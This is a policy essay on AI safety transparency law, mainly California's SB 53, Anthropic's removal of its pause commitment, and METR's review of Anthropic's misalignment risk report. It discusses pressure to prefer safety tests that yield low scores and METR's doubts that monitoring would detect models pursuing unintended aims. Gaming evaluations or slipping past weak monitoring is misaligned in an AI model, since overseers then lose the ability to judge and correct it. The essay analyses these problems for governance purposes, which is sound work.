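Companies have a strong incentive to word binding frameworks vaguely. A company that names a test risks a fine if it skips it, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate". Compulsory pre-analysis plans in economics could lead to vague wording for the same reason. California may have encouraged vague frameworks by letting each company choose its own rules. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for making companies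 disclose their intentions when the public needs verified compliance.

That complaint is slightly overstated, since companies must also follow their frameworks and publish results. There is also a case for loose rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. A law that named particular benchmarks in 2025 would have required companies to keep running some that their models had since mastered.

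Voluntary promises are weak in a different way, because a company can drop them when they become burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

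Karnofsky's account matters for registry design because a plan that forces a company to stop if a score is too high also gives its staff a reason to prefer tests that produce low scores. A voluntary registry would create less of this pressure, because a bad result would have no consequences, but it would also do less to stop a dangerous release.

There is better evidence that voluntary promises fade than that the law made documents vaguer. Anthropic dropped a major commitment, and people inside the company explained why competition had made it hard to keep. The evidence on vagueness is weaker because the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before the law took effect. However, SB 53 didn't protect Anthropic's promise to pause. Even if Anthropic had put the promise in its legal framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the change and a reason.

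### Whether model reports have changed

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of model reports from before and after SB 53. The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

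Carnegie's summary calls California's law an experiment and treats its results as still to come. It focuses on decisions the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also urges California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. These recommendations suggest weaknesses in the law, but they don't show whether companies now report more bad results.

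According to the report, one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports. Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. They completed the work before changing jobs, but readers may reasonably give extra weight to assessments from people without such connections.

Suitable baselines exist for judging whether California's SB 53 changed reporting. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out a month before the law took effect, and the STREAM assessments cover three model reports from spring 2025. But if new scores were higher, the increase would be hard to attribute to the law, because companies were also preparing for the EU's rules, the Hugging Face attack brought subpoenas and public anger in the middle of the law's first year, and newer models had more dangerous abilities to report.

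Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework broke only a promise. The Midas Project can now accuse such a company of breaking a law, and the company has to answer more carefully. OpenAI's replies to *Fortune* were about legal compliance but did not include the missing tiers.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that a company leaves out of its public reports. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developer did not intend, was low.

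METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for this, but a reader of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. A registry might have shown that more evidence existed, but only someone with access to that evidence could have explained what it meant.

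The review also shows why a list of tests isn't enough. METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the overall risk for different reasons, and the difference matters for the next, more capable model. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the evidence itself, so that other scientists can form their own view.

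Cotra accepts that investigators will have to withhold some information. METR's report on the attack had an appendix on its methods but did not include the prompts it used. Publishing the evidence would also help readers judge the reviewers, since a company could otherwise hire a friendly reviewer and publish only a favourable verdict. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

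Illinois will give auditors access to the largest companies from 2028, but access alone may not make their reviews demanding. Gallagher warns that an auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is so easy to follow. An auditor with a dated list of every planned test could make the review more demanding by asking what happened to any tests missing from the report.
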